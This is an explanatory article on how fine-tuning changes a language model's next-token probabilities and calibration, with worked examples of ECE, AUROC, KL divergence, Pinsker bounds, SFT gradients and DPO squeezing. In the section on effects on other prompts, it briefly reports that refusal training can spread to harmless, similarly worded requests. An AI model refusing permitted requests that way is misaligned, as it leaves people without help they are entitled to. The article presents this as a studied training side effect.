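# How fine-tuning shifts a language model's token distribution, and what the shift does to calibration and reliability

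## What do a language model's probabilities mean, and when are they calibrated?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, given the text so far. Chatbots and coding assistants write their answers by repeatedly drawing from those probabilities. Fine-tuning changes the probabilities by further training a model that has already learned from a very large body of text. Developers use it to suit the model to a subject such as law or medicine, or to a job such as answering questions. The probabilities can also be used to measure confidence. For example, a company might publish the answers to which its model gave a high probability and have a person check the rest. That use depends on calibration, which is how closely the probabilities match how often the answers are right. If a model is calibrated, answers to which it assigns a 70% probability are right 70%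 of the time.

### From scores to probabilities

The pieces of text are tokens, each a word or part of a word. In English, most tokens are close to whole words. The model's neural network computes a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A logit can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give an example with the context "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of only four tokens. Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of .44, .33, .15 and .08. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. They must add up to 1, so training can't raise one token's probability without lowering others.

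Developers can also sharpen or flatten the distribution without further training, by dividing all the logits by a number called the temperature before the softmax. This doesn't change the order of the tokens from most to least likely. At a temperature of 0.5, "all" rises from .44 to .59; at 10, the four tokens are almost equally likely.

To generate text, the program draws a token, adds it to the context and computes a new distribution. The probability of a whole text is therefore the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it. Suppose the continuation is "all the fish". "All" has a probability of .44, and in the textbook's example "the" then has .77. If "fish" then has .50, the probability of all three tokens is .44 × .77 × .50, or about .17.

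Such products shrink as texts get longer, so researchers usually work with the average negative logarithm of the token probabilities, called the cross-entropy loss. For the three tokens, the negative natural logarithms are 0.82, 0.26 and 0.69, which average 0.59. Perplexity is *e* raised to that average, here 1.81, which roughly matches the uncertainty of choosing among 1.8 equally likely tokens at each step. Lower is better for both measures, though perplexities are hard to compare between models that split text into tokens differently.

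Training also minimises cross-entropy, which gives the probabilities their meaning. The loss on each token depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. As Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) recall in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, the expected loss is lowest exactly when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. So a probability of .44 for "all" is a forecast about text, and tokens given that probability should come next 44% of the time. It doesn't measure whether the resulting sentence is true. A popular misconception can be a very probable continuation, and "Paris" can get a low probability right after a question about the capital of France because many answers begin with "The" or "It's".

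### The kinds of training

Pretraining produces a base model by minimising the cross-entropy loss over a very large collection of text, mostly from the web. Developers can then train the base model further in several ways. Continued pretraining applies the same loss to text from a new domain, such as medical articles. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies it to prompts paired with example answers, and usually only the answer tokens count. Preference training uses two answers to each prompt, one of which a person or another model has judged better, and makes the better answer more probable and the other less probable. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics. The model generates answers, and training makes the correct ones more probable.

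Continued pretraining and SFT still reward accurate prediction, at least of the text in the new training set. When training instead rewards correct answers, a model maximizes its expected reward by putting all the probability on the answer most likely to be rewarded, however doubtful that answer is.

Any of these methods can update all of a model's parameters, the numbers inside its network, or only a few. *LoRA* (Hu et al., 2021) introduced the best-known low-compute variant, low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It freezes each original weight matrix and adds to it the product of two much smaller matrices, which are the only part that training changes. On GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, this cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000. *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning in SFT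 on small and medium-sized datasets and in reinforcement learning, but fell behind when the dataset held more information than the small matrices could store.

### Measuring calibration

A calibration test needs two things for every answer: a confidence score and a verdict on whether the answer is right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. Take 100 answers in two groups. Sixty have a confidence of 0.9, and 45 of those are right, an accuracy of 0.75. The other forty have a confidence of 0.6, and 26 are right, an accuracy of 0.65. Each gap counts in proportion to the size of its group:

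ECE = (60/100) × |0.75 − 0.90| + (40/100) × |0.65 − 0.60| = 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.11

A reliability diagram plots the same numbers, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The first group falls below it, which means overconfidence, and the second falls above it, which means underconfidence. These errors don't cancel in ECE, but they partly cancel in the averages over all 100 answers, where confidence is 0.78 and accuracy is 0.71, a difference of only 0.07.

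Real confidence scores usually take more than two values, so researchers group them into bins, often ten of equal width. The bin boundaries somewhat affect the result, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, complain that few studies justify their choice of bins. A larger weakness, they add, is that a model can get an ECE near zero by giving every answer the same confidence, as long as that confidence equals its overall accuracy.

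### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

A model that assigns a confidence of 0.7 to every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding the wrong answers. Suppose another model answers ten questions, seven correctly with a confidence of 0.98 and three incorrectly with 0.92. Its average confidence is 0.96 and its accuracy is 0.70, so with all ten answers in the top bin, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.26. Rejecting every answer below 0.95 would still catch all three errors. The second model has good discrimination, meaning its confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever the absolute level.

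The most common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means chance. Suppose two right answers have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.3. The right answer has the higher confidence in three of the four right-wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so raising them all by the same amount doesn't change it.

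The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) starts from what a user might do with such a ranking. The evaluator throws out answers one at a time, least confident first, and tracks the average quality of those that remain. With the same four answers, accuracy begins at 0.50, rises to 0.67 when the 0.3 goes, drops back to 0.50 when the 0.6 goes, and ends at 1. An oracle that always discarded wrong answers first would trace 0.50, 0.67, 1 and 1, while random rejection would stay at 0.50 on average. PRR is the area that the confidence score gains over random rejection, divided by the area that the oracle gains:

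PRR = (area for the score − area for random) / (area for the oracle − area for random)

Summing the four steps instead of computing the true area gives a PRR of (2.67 − 2) / (3.17 − 2), or 0.57. A PRR of 1 matches the oracle, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value means the better answers tend to be rejected first. Studies differ in the details. *ReDAct* (2026), for example, stops the sum once half the answers have been rejected, because extreme rejection can inflate the apparent quality.

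PRR also accepts graded quality scores, so it suits translation, where few outputs are simply right or wrong. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026), a study of SFT, uses PRR instead of ECE for that reason. The study calls its results "calibration", but PRR measures ranking, so a lower PRR doesn't show that a model has become overconfident.

Whether calibration or ranking matters more depends on the use. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider ranking less useful in deployment. That seems right where somebody reads the number, as a doctor might read "90%" beside a diagnosis. But a system that only passes its least certain tenth of answers to a person needs only the ranking. A model that ranks well but is poorly calibrated is also easier to fix than one with the opposite fault, because a set of answers already marked right or wrong is enough to map its old scores to new ones. Such a mapping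 can't help a model that gives every answer 0.7, because all the answers would still share one score.

Some measures, such as the Brier score, depend on both properties. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so lower is better. It is 0.21 for the model that always gives 0.7 and 0.25 for the one that ranks its ten answers perfectly, so a reader may not be able to tell from the score alone which property has failed.

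### Where the confidence comes from

So far "confidence" has been a number that simply arrives with the answer. In practice researchers get it in several ways.

The simplest measure of a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to an answer token. In a multiple-choice test the whole answer is one letter, so the next-token distribution gives the probabilities of A, B, C and D directly. For longer answers, a common choice is the average log probability of the tokens, which keeps long texts from scoring low just because they are long. This average still measures how predictable the wording is, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" can score quite differently even though they make the same claim.

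Agreement among sampled answers measures confidence in a meaning rather than in a particular wording. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sample many answers to a question, use a second model to group those with the same meaning, and take the largest group's share as the confidence. If eight of ten answers mean Paris, the confidence is 0.8. This confidence can be high even when the answer is wrong because, as *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) notes, a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

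Finally, a user can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. If it replies "80%", that number is generated text. It is different from the probability the model gave to the token "80", and the softmax does not tie it to the probability of the answer. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when asked for a percentage, give a near-maximum figure more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The spread of their next-token distributions separates right answers from wrong ones considerably better.

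Earlier studies disagreed about whether stated or token confidence is better, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) found one reason, which is that token confidence depends on the text placed before the answer. Kim and Kang tested five open instruction-tuned models on four question-answering datasets, for 20 settings in all. They varied only that text when measuring token probabilities, keeping each answer, its stated confidence and whether it was judged correct the same. When the answer followed the bare question, token confidence had an average AUROC of .568, compared with .702 for stated confidence. When it followed the prompt that had originally produced it, which asked for a best guess and a probability, the AUROC of token confidence rose to .757. The average token score also rose from .149 to .732, so models that had looked underconfident in 18 settings looked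 overconfident in all 20. By comparison, changing the ECE estimator moved the gap between the two kinds of confidence by at most .027.

A fine-tuned model often runs with a different prompt from its base model, so a comparison of the two may mistake an effect of the prompt's wording for an effect of training. Kim and Kang found that this wording effect was weaker in base models but still present. We also can't assume that a result for one source of confidence holds for another. For example, SFT on answers that never mention confidence directly changes the probabilities of answer tokens, while any change in the confidence percentage the model states is a side effect.

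A model's accuracy can improve without its calibration improving. Guo and colleagues found that an image classifier's test error fell from 29% to 27% during part of its training, while its cross-entropy loss on the same test images got worse. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its training loss by raising its confidence, which makes it overconfident on new examples. Developers of large language models publish little that would reveal a similar effect. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmarks but no calibration results. OpenAI's older GPT-4 report had included calibration results.

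Base models are often well calibrated when the answer is a single token. Fine-tuning is meant to change their probabilities so that some answers become more likely. Afterward, an answer with a probability of 0.8 may no longer have an 80% chance of being right.

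## How is distance between two distributions over text measured?

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a base model on medical questions and answers, and its staff then start asking the model about employment law. Three distances matter here. Drift is the distance between the output distributions of the fine-tuned model and the base model. Measuring it requires both models and a set of prompts, but no correct answers. Domain distance is the distance between the medical text and the pretraining text. Measuring it requires samples of both, but developers rarely publish their pretraining text, so researchers often use the base model's loss on the medical text instead. Test distance is the distance between the staff's questions and the fine-tuning data, and measuring it requires samples of both.

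These three distances can vary separately. A model may stay close to its base after a short training run on very unfamiliar text, and move far from it after many passes over familiar text. The employment questions are far from the fine-tuning data but may be close to the pretraining text, since the web contains plenty of text about law.

### KL divergence and total variation

In a given context, a base model might assign four tokens probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, and the fine-tuned model might assign them 0.43, 0.29, 0.26 and 0.02. Most of the probability that shifts moves from the first token to the third.

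Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' token probabilities, here (0.17 + 0.01 + 0.18 + 0) / 2 = 0.18. It is also the largest change in the probability of any set of tokens. Here that set is the first two tokens, whose combined probability falls from 0.90 to 0.72. Total variation lies between 0 and 1 and doesn't depend on the order in which the distributions are compared.

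KL divergence is the average log ratio between the two probabilities, weighted by the distribution that comes first:

KL(P‖Q) = sum over tokens of P × ln(P/Q)

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which equals 1.44 bits. The example gives two different answers:

KL(base‖tuned) = 0.60 ln(0.60/0.43) + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.29) + 0.08 ln(0.08/0.26) + 0 = 0.200 + 0.010 − 0.094 = 0.116

KL(tuned‖base) = 0.43 ln(0.43/0.60) + 0.29 ln(0.29/0.30) + 0.26 ln(0.26/0.08) + 0 = −0.143 − 0.010 + 0.306 = 0.153

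KL(tuned‖base) and KL(base‖tuned) use the same log ratios with opposite signs, but weight them differently. The third token's probability changes by the largest factor, and its weight is 0.08 in KL(base‖tuned) and 0.26 in KL(tuned‖base). So KL(tuned‖base) is large when the fine-tuned model often produces text that the base model rarely would, and KL(base‖tuned) is large when the fine-tuned model almost never produces text that the base model often does.

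The two directions of KL divergence can give extremely different values. If a base model writes half its answers in prose and half as bullet points, and fine-tuning completely removes the bullet points but changes nothing else, KL(tuned‖base) is only ln 2 (0.69 nats), while KL(base‖tuned) is infinite. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026), a paper on evaluating text generators, applies the same distinction to generated and real text. It calls KL(generator‖text) "mode-seeking" because a generator can score well on it while leaving out whole kinds of text, and it calls the reverse direction "coverage-sensitive".

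### Unfamiliar text and unpredictable text

The cross-entropy loss has a KL divergence inside it. Suppose that in medical text the four tokens follow the context with frequencies of exactly 0.43, 0.29, 0.26 and 0.02. The base model's expected loss is then 1.30 nats. Even a perfect predictor would have a loss of 1.15, because the next token really is uncertain. That minimum is the text's entropy, and the remaining 0.15 is KL(text‖base):

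expected cross-entropy = entropy of the text + KL(text‖model)

Averaging −ln Q = −ln P + ln(P/Q) over the text splits the expected loss into the text's entropy and a KL term. Fine-tuning can't change the entropy, so SFT lowers the expected loss only by lowering the KL term. The base model's perplexity is 3.7, and the lowest possible is 3.2.

A high perplexity can therefore mean that the text is unfamiliar or just unpredictable. A list of random digits has a perplexity of 10 per digit even for a perfect model. A fixed legal formula that the model has never seen might also have a perplexity of 10, but nearly all of that loss would be KL, which training could remove, so only the formula is far from the model in a useful sense.

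The entropy and KL parts of the loss are hard to separate in practice. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) proves that the split holds exactly for any fixed test text when observed frequencies replace true ones, but adds that the entropy part matters only for very short contexts. A long context almost never occurs twice, so it has only one observed next token. Its observed entropy is therefore zero, and the whole loss counts as KL. Sampling many texts doesn't solve the problem either. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* notes that the naive entropy estimate from N sampled texts is log N, whether the source can produce hundreds of texts or billions.

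A rough upper limit on the entropy is easier to find, because no model's expected loss can be lower than the entropy. In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) estimate the entropy of the Pile, a large public collection of pretraining text, at about 0.71 bits per byte, the lowest average loss among the models they compare. A byte is about one English letter.

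Comparing two models on the same text doesn't require knowing the text's entropy, because it cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other. If fine-tuning cuts the expected loss on medical text from 1.30 to 1.15, KL(text‖model) also falls by 0.15.

### Estimating the distance between two models

For one token, we can compute KL exactly by adding up its terms over the whole vocabulary. For whole responses, the sum runs over every possible text, so we can only estimate it. The usual method is to sample responses from the fine-tuned model and average the log ratio of the two models' probabilities for them. The estimate is right on average but noisy. In the four-token example, drawing the first token contributes −0.33 and drawing the third contributes +1.18, so a small sample can give a negative estimate even though KL is never negative.

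Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, reduce the noise by using the full next-token distributions that both models already compute at each position in a sampled response. Their estimator calculates the exact KL between the two distributions at each position and adds up the results. This works because the KL between the models' distributions over whole responses equals the expected sum of the per-token KLs along responses drawn from the fine-tuned model. The estimate is never negative, and its variance is never higher than that of the simple average.

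They tested this on a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on film reviews, which they trained further with preference pairs to write positive ones. Over 512 prompts, the KL from the further-trained model to the earlier one averaged 6.76 nats per response. With one sampled response per prompt, their estimate had a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with 0.16 for the simple average. A widely used alternative, which adds a correction to keep each sample's contribution from going negative, gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. Its correction contains the earlier model's probability divided by the further-trained model's, and this ratio becomes very large when the further-trained model writes a negative review.

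Drift depends on the prompts, so a model has no single drift value. The hospital's model might differ greatly from its base on medical questions and hardly at all on recipes. Averaging the per-token KL over a fixed set of documents instead of the model's own responses also gives a different number.

Sampling becomes expensive when researchers want to compare hundreds of models, since every pair needs its own calculation. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) introduced a method that generates no text. Every model computes the log probability of the same 10,000 passages from the Pile, which average 972 bytes, and those 10,000 numbers serve as its coordinates. The distance between two models then comes from how unevenly their log probabilities differ:

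KL(A‖B) ≈ ½ × variance, across passages, of (ln A(passage) − ln B(passage))

The approximation assumes that both models are close to the distribution the passages came from. It gives the same value in both directions and can be rough. If we treat the four tokens in the earlier example as passages, half the variance is 0.08 when weighted by the base model's probabilities and 0.19 when weighted by the fine-tuned model's, while the true KLs are 0.116 and 0.153. Variance also ignores the average difference, so if fine-tuning made every Pile passage a thousand times less likely in order to favor chat replies, the estimated distance would be zero.

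Kishino and colleagues used these coordinates to compare 66 fine-tuned models with the models they came from. The median distance was 0.40 bits per byte, a unit they used because the models split text into tokens differently. The mean was 1.5, so a few models must have moved very far. Random pairs of models of the same type, such as two Llama 2 models, had a median of 0.95, and random pairs of any type had 2.2. Rounding a model's weights to 8 bits to save memory moved it by a median of 0.44, slightly more than the median for fine-tuning. All the passages came from the Pile, though, and a medical model may well have changed more on medical text.

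### Comparing bodies of text

Researchers have no standard way to measure domain distance or test distance, both of which compare texts. A simple method is to count n-grams, which are short runs of consecutive tokens, in each set of texts and compute the KL divergence between the two frequency tables. This captures differences in vocabulary and phrasing but not in meaning. Embedding methods use another model to turn each document into a list of numbers, so that documents with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers can then measure how close a new document is to its nearest neighbor in the pretraining text, or compare the two full sets of lists, as the MAUVE score does. Others use the base model's perplexity, but this can be high either because the text is unfamiliar to the model or because it is inherently hard to predict.

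These measures don't agree well. In *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023) tested whether similarity predicts accuracy, and also compared the measures with each other. They compared a set of benchmark tasks with the Pile and with C4, another pretraining collection, and found no significant correlation between the measures. For the Pile, n-gram KL and MAUVE had a correlation of −0.41. The negative sign is expected, since KL rises with distance and MAUVE with similarity. But n-gram KL and perplexity had a correlation of −0.11, which would have been positive if they agreed. Correcting for multiple comparisons made the tests less sensitive, so they may have missed some real agreement.

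Large differences between distributions are easier to detect than small ones. Translating an English dataset into other languages moved its token frequencies much further from those of the mostly English Pile, although the measure was too coarse to rank the distant languages precisely. Whether medicine is further than law from a model's pretraining text may depend on the measure.

### What a distance can guarantee

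Suppose a test gives each response a score between 0 and 1, such as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Fine-tuning shifts probability from some responses to others, and total variation is the amount it shifts. At worst, all of that probability moves from responses that score 1 to responses that score 0. So the expected score can't change by more than the total variation. Pinsker's inequality connects this to KL in nats:

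change in expected score ≤ total variation ≤ √(KL/2)

In the four-token example, total variation is 0.18, and the two KLs give limits of 0.24 and 0.28. *TMS* (Khan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on fine-tuning with a model's own earlier outputs, proves a bound of this kind for drift, averaged over a test's prompts. Its limit is √(2 × KL), twice as large as necessary, because the proof doesn't use the fact that scores are never negative.

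The KL has to be measured on the same prompts as the test, because a small KL on medical prompts doesn't guarantee a small change on arithmetic. The bound also applies only to sampled responses. If a program always picks the most likely token, a drop in one token's probability from 0.501 to 0.499 can change the entire answer.

A similar argument works when the model stays fixed and the questions change. Each answer's correctness (1 or 0) minus its confidence gives a difference between −1 and 1. ECE takes the absolute value of the average difference in each confidence group, which is the same as multiplying the group's differences by −1 when their average is negative. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, therefore write ECE as the largest average the differences can have after each is multiplied by a weight between −1 and 1 that depends only on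 confidence.

Now fix any such weights. Each weighted difference still lies between −1 and 1, so moving probability from one question to another changes it by at most 2, and the average changes by at most twice the total variation. Since that is true for every choice of weights, it is true for the choice that gives the largest average:

change in ECE ≤ 2 × total variation ≤ √(2 × KL)

If the KL between the old and new data is 0.005 nats, ECE can rise by at most 0.10. At 0.5 nats the limit is 1, which is no constraint because ECE can never exceed 1. This KL is measured over the questions together with whether the model answers them correctly. Similarly worded questions therefore don't guarantee a small KL if the right answers have changed, as they might for the same legal question in another country.

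No such guarantee for ECE exists when the model changes. An example from Gopalan and Hu applies to a model judging statements true or false. Half the statements are true, and the model gives each one a 0.50 probability of being true, so its ECE is 0. Suppose training moves that probability to 0.51 for the true statements and 0.49 for the false ones. The model has improved, and its KL from the old one is only about 0.0002 nats, yet its ECE is now 0.49, because everything it rates at 0.51 is true and everything it rates at 0.49 is false. Binning doesn't reliably help, since the two values fall into the same bin if the number of equal bins is odd and into different bins if it is even. A variant called smooth calibration error weights the gaps between confidence and accuracy using only functions that change gradually with confidence. It can change by at most twice the average change in confidence,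 so in this example it changes by at most 0.02.

The bounds on scores have a different weakness. They loosen as responses get longer, because KL adds up over tokens. At 0.04 nats per token, a 50-token answer accumulates 2 nats, and Pinsker's limit is √(2/2) = 1, so the score could change from perfect to zero. For KLs of 2 or more, *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) recommends the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which limits total variation to √(1 − e^(−KL)). This limit never exceeds 1, but it soon gets too close to 1 to be much more useful.

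| Case | Total KL (nats) | Pinsker limit | Bretagnolle–Huber limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens at 0.0004 nats each | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 50 tokens at 0.01 nats each | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 50 tokens at 0.04 nats each | 2 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| GPT-2 after training for positive reviews | 6.76 | 1.84 | 0.999 |
| Medical-Llama3-8B and Llama 3 8B, per Pile passage | 138.6 | 8.32 | 1.000 |

The last KL, an estimate from *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector*, is only 0.21 bits per byte, about half the median that Kishino and colleagues found for fine-tuning. So for answers of more than a few words, ordinary fine-tuning shifts the distribution far too much for these inequalities to rule anything out. They are still useful for single-token answers, such as the letter in a multiple-choice test.

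They are also only upper limits. A model that learns to open every answer with "In short" can have a total variation near 1 from its base and still get the same questions right. Only experiments can show whether drift goes along with lost abilities in practice.

The same inequality also limits how much a model can improve without drifting. Khan and colleagues used SFT to raise the accuracy of an instruction-tuned model with 1.5 billion parameters from 48.1% to 62.4% on MATH, a set of competition problems. If those scores come from sampled answers, a gain of 0.143 requires an average KL of at least 2 × 0.143², or 0.04 nats per response. That is less than a hundredth of the 6.76 nats in the GPT-2 experiment, so in principle a model can improve this much with very little drift.

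## How does fine-tuning change token probabilities, and which tokens change?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of the next token at each position in an example answer. The other tokens together lose the same amount of probability, and a short calculation shows which ones lose it.

### One training step

Write *z* for a token's logit and *p* for its probability. Putting the softmax into the loss gives

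loss = −ln p(observed) = −z(observed) + ln(sum of e^z over all tokens)

The gradient of this loss with respect to a token's logit is p − 1 for the observed token and p for every other token, where p is the model's current probability for that token. Training moves each logit against its gradient, so the observed token's logit rises in proportion to 1 − p, and every other token's logit falls in proportion to its own p.

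In the earlier four-token context, the probabilities are 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02. If the third token is the one in the training text, the gradients are 0.60, 0.30, −0.92 and 0.02, which add up to zero. A step of size 1 raises the third logit by 0.92 and lowers the others by 0.60, 0.30 and 0.02. The table shows the result of this step and of repeating it on the same example.

| | First token | Second token | Third token (observed) | Fourth token | Loss |
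|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.080 | 0.020 | 2.53 |
| After 1 step | 0.427 | 0.288 | 0.260 | 0.025 | 1.35 |
| After 2 steps | 0.262 | 0.203 | 0.512 | 0.023 | 0.67 |
| After 3 steps | 0.165 | 0.135 | 0.682 | 0.019 | 0.38 |
| After 5 steps | 0.087 | 0.075 | 0.825 | 0.013 | 0.19 |

The first step produces almost exactly the "fine-tuned" distribution used earlier to illustrate KL divergence. Nearly all the lost probability comes from the first token, which loses 0.173, while the second loses 0.012. The fourth token gains a little probability even though its logit fell, because the logits of the two leading tokens fell much further.

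In a real model, training changes the network's parameters, which changes the logits. How far the logits move depends on the learning rate and the network, and one step usually moves them much less than this one did.

### Why the probabilities keep sharpening

After two steps, the third token ranks first. A program that always picks the most likely token would now reproduce the training text, and more training on this example wouldn't change its output. But the loss is still 0.67 and the gradient on the third logit is still −0.49, so three more steps raise the token's probability from 0.51 to 0.82. The gradient is zero only at a probability of 1, which a softmax never quite reaches.

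This happens because a long context usually appears only once in fine-tuning data, with a single continuation, even when several others would have been just as good. Each further pass over the data then raises the probability of the same tokens again. If the same context appeared many times with varied continuations, and the third token followed it in 26% of cases, the average gradient on that token's logit would be p − 0.26, and the updates would cancel out once its probability reached 0.26. If the sharpening carries over to new questions without a matching rise in accuracy, the model becomes overconfident.

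The rule also explains why fine-tuning affects some tokens far more than others. A token with a probability of 0.99 gets a push of only 0.01, while one with a probability of 0.08 gets a push of 0.92. So most of the learning comes from tokens that the base model predicted badly.

### Effects on other prompts

Training on one example also changes the model's answers to other prompts, because they all share the same parameters. For example, training an image classifier on a handwritten 4 also raises the probability it gives to "4" when the image shows a 9. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analyze these side effects one update at a time. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, gives their formula, which in simplified notation is

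change in log probabilities on another prompt ≈ −learning rate × A × K × G

In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) calls the three factors normalization (A), similarity (K) and prediction gap (G). G is the gradient from the worked example, which is p − 1 for the observed token and p for every other token. K measures how much a parameter change that moves the logits on the training prompt also moves the logits on the other prompt. A converts changes in logits into changes in log probabilities by subtracting the average logit change, weighted by the model's current probabilities. The approximation holds for small steps, and its error grows with the square of the learning rate.

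Suppose the model gives the same four tokens probabilities of 0.50, 0.40, 0.05 and 0.05 on a related prompt, which is similar enough that each logit moves a fifth as much there as on the original example. One training step on the original example then raises the third token's probability on the related prompt from 0.050 to 0.065 and lowers the first token's from 0.50 to 0.48. This happens even though the related prompt was not a training example. The developer may want this effect, since a model that learned only its training prompts would be of little use. But it can also do harm, because training a model to refuse a dangerous question could make it more likely to refuse a harmless one with similar wording.

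The formula applies directly to a single prediction. A whole answer is harder to analyze because the context for each token includes the tokens before it, so *Discern Truth from Falsehood* analyzes only the first token. This is less of a limitation for refusals than it would be for mathematical proofs, since the first few words of a response often determine whether it is a refusal.

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* also suggests, as a hypothesis, that the same mechanism strengthens certain false answers. After fine-tuning, a model may answer question A with phrases or facts it learned from the answer to question B. In terms of the formula, this would happen because the two questions are similar enough that raising the probability of B's answer for question B also raises it for question A.

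### What happens when training pushes an answer down

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) only trains a model to raise the probability of the tokens in its example answers. Preference training and reinforcement learning also train it to lower the probability of answers that a judge or a program has marked as worse.

If training instead pushes down the fourth token in the example with probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, again with a step of size 1, all the signs reverse. The fourth logit falls by 0.98 and the others rise by 0.60, 0.30 and 0.08, which gives new probabilities of 0.687, 0.254, 0.054 and 0.005. The first token gains 0.087, mostly from the second and third tokens, because the fourth had only 0.02 to lose. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. Each of the other logits rises in proportion to its token's probability, so the most likely token becomes more likely relative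 to every other token, including those that training was not meant to discourage.

Pushing down the first token, which is likely, by the same step instead raises all three alternatives, giving probabilities of 0.440, 0.443, 0.095 and 0.022. The squeezing comes from pushing down hard on an answer that the model was already unlikely to give.

Ren and Sutherland's analysis helps to explain an earlier observation about direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular form of preference training. Running DPO for too long makes even the preferred answers less likely when the model gave both answers in a pair a low probability to begin with, as it may if people or other models wrote them. Training pushes the preferred answer's probability up, but pushing the rejected answer's probability down can lower the preferred one by more, and the probability shifts to outputs that were already likely. Answers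 sampled from the model itself usually start with a higher probability, which is one reason to train on those instead.

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds the same problem in models that take both images and text. It traces the squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already ranks far below the preferred ones. DPO pushes less as the gap between the two answers grows, but often still pushes the rejected answer down too hard. If this explanation is right, preference training can avoid the problem by controlling that push.

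### Loss of variety under SFT

If SFT keeps sharpening the distribution, repeated samples should become more alike. In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) tested this on six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, including three that had completed only pretraining. They trained each model for one pass over Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 instructions with answers, then sampled ten responses to every test prompt. In one test, the models wrote the ending of a four-sentence story, and in another they answered 129 short everyday requests. Self-BLEU, a score from 0 to 100, measured how much the ten responses shared words and phrases. Another language model graded their quality from 0 to 5.

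Overlap roughly doubled on the stories for most models and more than tripled on the short requests for several. The one exception was Qwen-3-8B, whose overlap on the stories fell from 24.9 to 22.3. Its developers had already trained it further after pretraining, and it kept reasoning step by step instead of finishing the story. The results for Mistral's 12-billion-parameter model are typical of the other models.

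| Mistral-12B | Story overlap | Story quality | Request overlap | Request quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 11.4 | 3.9 | 12.7 | 3.8 |
| Ordinary SFT | 22.5 | 4.8 | 44.5 | 4.2 |
| SFT with focal loss | 16.8 | 4.7 | 29.3 | 4.1 |
| SFT with GEM | 14.3 | 4.6 | 27.7 | 4.1 |
| SFT with both combined | 12.7 | 4.6 | 21.2 | 4.0 |

When the ordinary SFT model was asked ten times for a funny joke, seven of its answers were drawn from the same two jokes, one about scientists who don't trust atoms and the other about a chicken that goes to a séance.

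Losing some of the variety did no harm, because quality rose at the same time and part of a base model's variety is rambling. A different training loss in the same study lowered the overlap on the stories to 3.7, but quality dropped to 2.5.

Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute the rest to "ignorance", where the model fails to learn rare patterns in the new data, and "forgetting", where it loses rare options it learned in pretraining. Both fit the gradient rule. If a phrase begins one answer in a hundred, training on the other ninety-nine lowers the phrase's probability, and a short run may end before the few answers that begin with it have raised it to 1%. If the base model knew a good answer that the new data never contains, no example raises that answer's probability.

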